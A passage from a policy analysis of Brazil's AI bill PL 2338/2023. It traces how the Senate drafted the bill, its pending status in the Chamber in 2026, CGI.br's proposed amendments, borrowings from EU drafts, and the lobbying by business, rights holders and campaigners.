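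The interviewee didn't name the parliamentarian who wrote the bill or give the bill's number. Brazilians usually use that name for PL 2630/2020, which Senator Alessandro Vieira introduced in May 2020, about six months after Berlin. The study doesn't show whether Vieira attended, though that would be an easy hoop test.

There are two other reasons for caution. The European Commission didn't propose the Digital Services Act until December 2020, so nobody at the Berlin meeting could have learned much about its contents. And the Brazilian Congress had opened a joint inquiry into fake news in September 2019, two months before the meeting, so legislators were already looking for ways to address the problem.

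The interviewee also recalled, more usefully, that the parliamentarians they had talked to in 2019 later invited them to the first meetings on the bill. Berlin may therefore have influenced whom the drafters consulted, which is a plausible effect for a forum. The interviewee doesn't mention any clause that changed as a result of the consultation.

The Senate passed the bill in June 2020, but it never became law. In May 2023 the Chamber took it off the agenda on the day of a planned vote, after opposition parties and Google had campaigned against it, and in April 2024 the Chamber's president announced a working group to write a new text. In March 2026 CGI.br still described a law on digital platforms as a possibility. Even if the interviewee is right about everything, the IGF influenced a bill and not a binding rule.

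### How the Senate wrote the AI bill

Brazil's Congress had several AI bills before the current one. Senator Styvenson Valentim proposed a national policy to encourage AI development (Senado Federal, 2019). Deputy Eduardo Bismarck's PL 21/2020, a short bill consisting mostly of principles, passed the Chamber in 2021. *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, a report by the international civil society alliance CIVICUS, quotes a description of the first draft as "really favored by the industry" and credits Brazilian campaigners with pushing it back.

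In 2022 the Senate appointed a commission of 18 jurists, chaired by a judge of one of the country's highest courts, to write a replacement. The commission held hearings and delivered a draft in December. The Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced it in May 2023 as PL 2338/2023. RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, an opinion article from that August, describes the bill as reflecting the jurists' views. The text therefore came from lawyers whom the Senate had picked. In how they were chosen, they resembled the European Commission's HLEG more than CGI.br, whose non-governmental members are elected.

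A temporary Senate committee took over the bill in August 2023, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's text. It held 12 public hearings, according to *Nota Legislativa relacionada ao PL 2338/2023*, a note by the engineers' union SEESP that calls the process broadly participatory. Some hearings were lopsided. The Senate's agenda for one on classifying risks, the subject on which the text later changed most, lists four speakers, all of whom came from business or advised it.

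The written consultation was open for two weeks in spring 2024 and drew more than 2,000 pages of submissions, according to ITS Rio's *Requerimento por transparência na consulta pública do Projeto de Lei 2.338/2023* (2024). Nine days after the deadline, the Senate had not published any of them, so the institute wrote to complain. Such submissions can show who asked for a phrase before it appeared in the bill.

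Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the Senate's official record, shows how much depended on Gomes. Senators filed nearly 200 amendments in committee, and Gomes's final report accepted 84 of them in whole or in part. The committee approved the report on 5 December 2024. Five days later the full Senate adopted it with one drafting adjustment, after rejecting every further amendment that hadn't been withdrawn. Four senators recorded votes against it. The same day, the Senate shelved Valentim's and Bismarck's bills and five others.

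CGI.br came late to the AI bill. It made AI a priority for 2024 to 2027, and its members received a briefing on the bill in July 2024, according to the slides in CGI.br's *PL 2338/2023 sobre o desenvolvimento, implementação e uso de Sistemas* (2024). By then the rapporteur had presented a full draft in April and a revision on 4 July. CGI.br's public note on the Senate-approved bill, *Nota Pública sobre PL 2.338/2023 e regulação de sistemas de Inteligência Artificial* (2025), is dated 14 November 2025, eleven months after the vote. Individual members may well have advised senators earlier, but nothing in the Senate's record links a provision to CGI.br. For the Marco Civil, by contrast, the Ministry of Justice had CGI.br's principles before it began drafting.

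### Status in December 2026

PL 2338/2023 is still a bill, so it is not binding. The Senate sent it to the Chamber in March 2025, and on 4 April the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ordered the creation of a special committee of 34 deputies (Congresso em Foco, 2025). The work plan, *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025), scheduled hearings between June and September 2025, followed by a report and a vote. The rapporteur is Aguinaldo Ribeiro.

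On 9 June 2026 Motta ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro had not finished the report, other measures were blocking the agenda, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Any change the Chamber makes will send the bill back to the Senate. Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, during the election campaign (PB Agora, 2026, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*), and the bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*). In early December deputies finished voting on a different technology bill, about competition in digital markets (Câmara dos Deputados, *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*).

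Because the AI bill came from the Senate, it won't lapse when the current legislature ends in January 2027. If the Chamber approves it, the Senate must consider any amendments before the bill goes to the president for signature.

A companion bill, PL 6237/2025, is also pending. The Senate had made the data protection authority, ANPD, the coordinator of AI regulation, but under Brazil's constitution only the president can propose laws that give new duties to federal agencies, so the government introduced the bill to fix this. ANPD had wanted the role since 2023, when it described itself in *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)* (2023) as the key authority for regulating AI. CGI.br has asked for a smaller role, offering to join the planned committee on AI regulation and innovation. Joining would give it a formal voice like the one it has under the Marco Civil.

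### CGI.br's amendments and the earlier texts

In March 2026 CGI.br published a technical note with amendments written out clause by clause, so its influence is much easier to test than that of a EuroDIG Message. The table compares four of the note's proposals with the bill Pacheco (2023) introduced, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, and with the text the Senate passed.

| Subject | Bill of May 2023 | Senate text, December 2024 | CGI.br, March 2026 |
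|---|---|---|---|
| Working out a system's risk level before release | Compulsory | Optional | Compulsory, with a simpler version for small firms |
| Credit scoring | High-risk | Not on the high-risk list | High-risk if AI plays a decisive part |
| Live facial recognition in public places | For policing, only under a specific federal law and with a judge's permission | Banned, with four exceptions | Banned, with any exceptions left to regulators and a specific law |
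| AI that moderates online content | No provision | Only a separate law may regulate it | Delete that restriction |

CGI.br's argument for requiring developers to assess their systems' risk levels is hard to rebut. The bill's bans and its duties for high-risk systems depend on a system's risk level, but under Article 12 of the Senate text, a developer "may" assess it. Firms that do so get credit for good practice and possibly quicker treatment later, but a firm that would rather not know the level can skip the assessment. CGI.br proposes changing *poderá* ("may") to *deverá* ("must") and adding that regulators can simplify the assessment.

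The facial recognition proposal is based on how the technology works. The Senate's exceptions to the ban cover criminal investigations with a judge's authorisation, searches for victims and missing people, crimes in progress, and recapturing fugitives. CGI.br points out that nobody can switch on a camera for a crime in progress without having predicted the crime. To find one wanted person, a camera has to scan everyone who passes, all the time, so the exceptions permit the constant monitoring that the ban is meant to prevent. The note reports 495 active facial recognition projects in Brazilian policing, which potentially monitor 87 million people. It also cites Buenos Aires, where officials used a system for finding about 40,000 fugitives to obtain personal information on about 10 million people.

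The note describes how the credit bureau Serasa classified customers into categories such as "ageing in the periphery" and "excluded from the system". If credit scoring isn't classed as high-risk, people have no right under the bill to an explanation or to show that the generalisation is wrong in their case.

These proposals cannot have influenced the Senate's text, because CGI.br published them 15 months after the vote. They could still influence the Chamber's text, but three of the four would move the bill back towards the jurists' draft. If Ribeiro's report makes the risk check compulsory again, Ribeiro may have taken that from either CGI.br or the 2023 bill, which the deputies already have.

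The note also proposes banning AI systems meant to produce sexual images of people without their consent. The EU added a very similar ban to the AI Act a few months later. Neither necessarily copied the other. CGI.br cites the images that xAI's Grok produced in January 2026, a widely known scandal that could have prompted both proposals.

NIC.br mainly supplied data. To argue for stronger protection against sexual deepfakes, the note cites a survey by NIC.br's research centre that found 90% of Brazilians aged 9 to 17 are online. The Brazilian IGF, which CGI.br has organised since 2011, produces session reports rather than amendments, so any effect it has on a law is as hard to show as the global forum's.

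### The EU as a model

Drafters who borrow ideas from abroad often keep some of the foreign wording. Brazilian law usually calls a human being, as distinct from a company, a *pessoa natural*, and so do most of the clauses CGI.br quotes from the Senate text. Two clauses on predicting crime instead use *pessoas singulares*, the equivalent term in Portugal and in the Portuguese versions of EU law.

One of these clauses lists as high-risk any system that predicts "the occurrence or recurrence of an actual or potential infraction" by profiling people. This is almost a literal translation of an item on the high-risk list in the Commission's 2021 proposal. The other clause bans systems that assess people's personality traits or past behaviour to estimate the risk that they will commit crimes, much as the European Parliament's 2023 amendments did. CGI.br noticed that the two clauses contradict each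 other and proposed deleting the prediction passage from the high-risk list. The Brazilian drafters seem to have added the newer EU rule and forgotten to remove the older one.

The definition of AI changed in the same way. Pacheco's bill defined AI as a system that infers how to reach its objectives through machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches, the formula that the Council of the EU adopted in December 2022. The Senate's final version refers to "explicit or implicit" objectives, as do the OECD's 2023 revision and the AI Act.

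So the EU's drafts explain much of the bill's structure and some of its exact words, but not the places where the Senate was more lenient. The AI Act treats assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and it requires a provider who thinks a listed system isn't high-risk to document why. The Senate had both ideas in its 2023 text and dropped them.

### Business and campaigners

Business influence is the obvious explanation for the bill's lenient parts, but the evidence is only circumstantial. A note on the website of the software industry association, ABES (2023), opposed any preset risk categories and called for each sector's regulator to handle AI. It cited the 4,098 rules that the civil aviation agency alone had issued since 2006. The Senate rejected the industry's main demand by keeping the categories, but two smaller changes suit companies: the risk check became optional and credit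 scoring was dropped. The Senate's record lists the amendments by number and senator and doesn't show who asked for them.

Party politics probably contributed as much to the restriction on regulating content moderation. Opposition senators had objected that the bill would let the government regulate social media, and in the last days before the committee's vote the rapporteur removed recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list.

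Musicians, publishers and other rights holders have the best-documented success in changing the bill. In 2024 they asked senators for provisions to protect creators, in a letter published by Pro-Música Brasil (2024), a record industry body. The original bill had little on copyright beyond an exemption for data mining by research bodies, journalists, museums and libraries. The version the Senate passed has a section on copyright, which Caldero reports would make AI developers pay rights holders. A dated request followed by a matching section is stronger evidence of influence than anything available for CGI.br, which praised the section after the vote.

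Civil society groups also commented on the bill before CGI.br did. In August 2023 the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights organisations, published *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023*, which CGI.br's note cites for the argument that mass surveillance exceeds what prosecuting crimes requires. In May 2024 the coalition commented on the rapporteur's draft together with a campaign against facial recognition whose name means "get my face out of your sights" (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2024). It didn't get a ban without exceptions. CIVICUS makes the larger claim that campaigners defeated the industry-friendly approach of the first draft. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly an interview with one Brazilian researcher and an article the researcher co-wrote. The Senate's decision to appoint the jurists would also explain the change, and campaigners may have been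 one reason for that decision.

CGI.br may still have something to add because its amendments have already gone through four business representatives and nine government representatives, the kinds of people the coalition would have to persuade. The wording includes compromises, such as a lighter risk check for small firms and the option for regulators to allow some police use of facial recognition later. A rapporteur who needs votes from several parties might find these compromises more useful than a campaign's demand for a total ban. This is the best argument for a standing forum, but it has not yet been shown to hold.

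Companies have also had the chance to speak at hearings in the Chamber. Telecoms operators did so in September 2025, as did Raúl Echeberría, who heads a Latin American association of internet companies and once chaired the board of the Internet Society. In his slides for deputies, *Inteligência Artificial* (Echeberría, 2025), the association describes itself as the region's most visible representative of the digital private sector. Experience in internet governance forums is evidently useful to lobbyists too.

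Ribeiro's report will allow a proper test of CGI.br's influence. CGI.br's clause on credit covers scores produced with the *envolvimento determinante* ("decisive involvement") of AI, a phrase that wasn't in the 2023 bill's clause on credit. If the phrase appears in the Chamber's text, CGI.br will have a strong claim to have written part of the law, unless someone else proposed the same words first. If the Chamber only restores the 2023 wording, the jurists will have the better claim.
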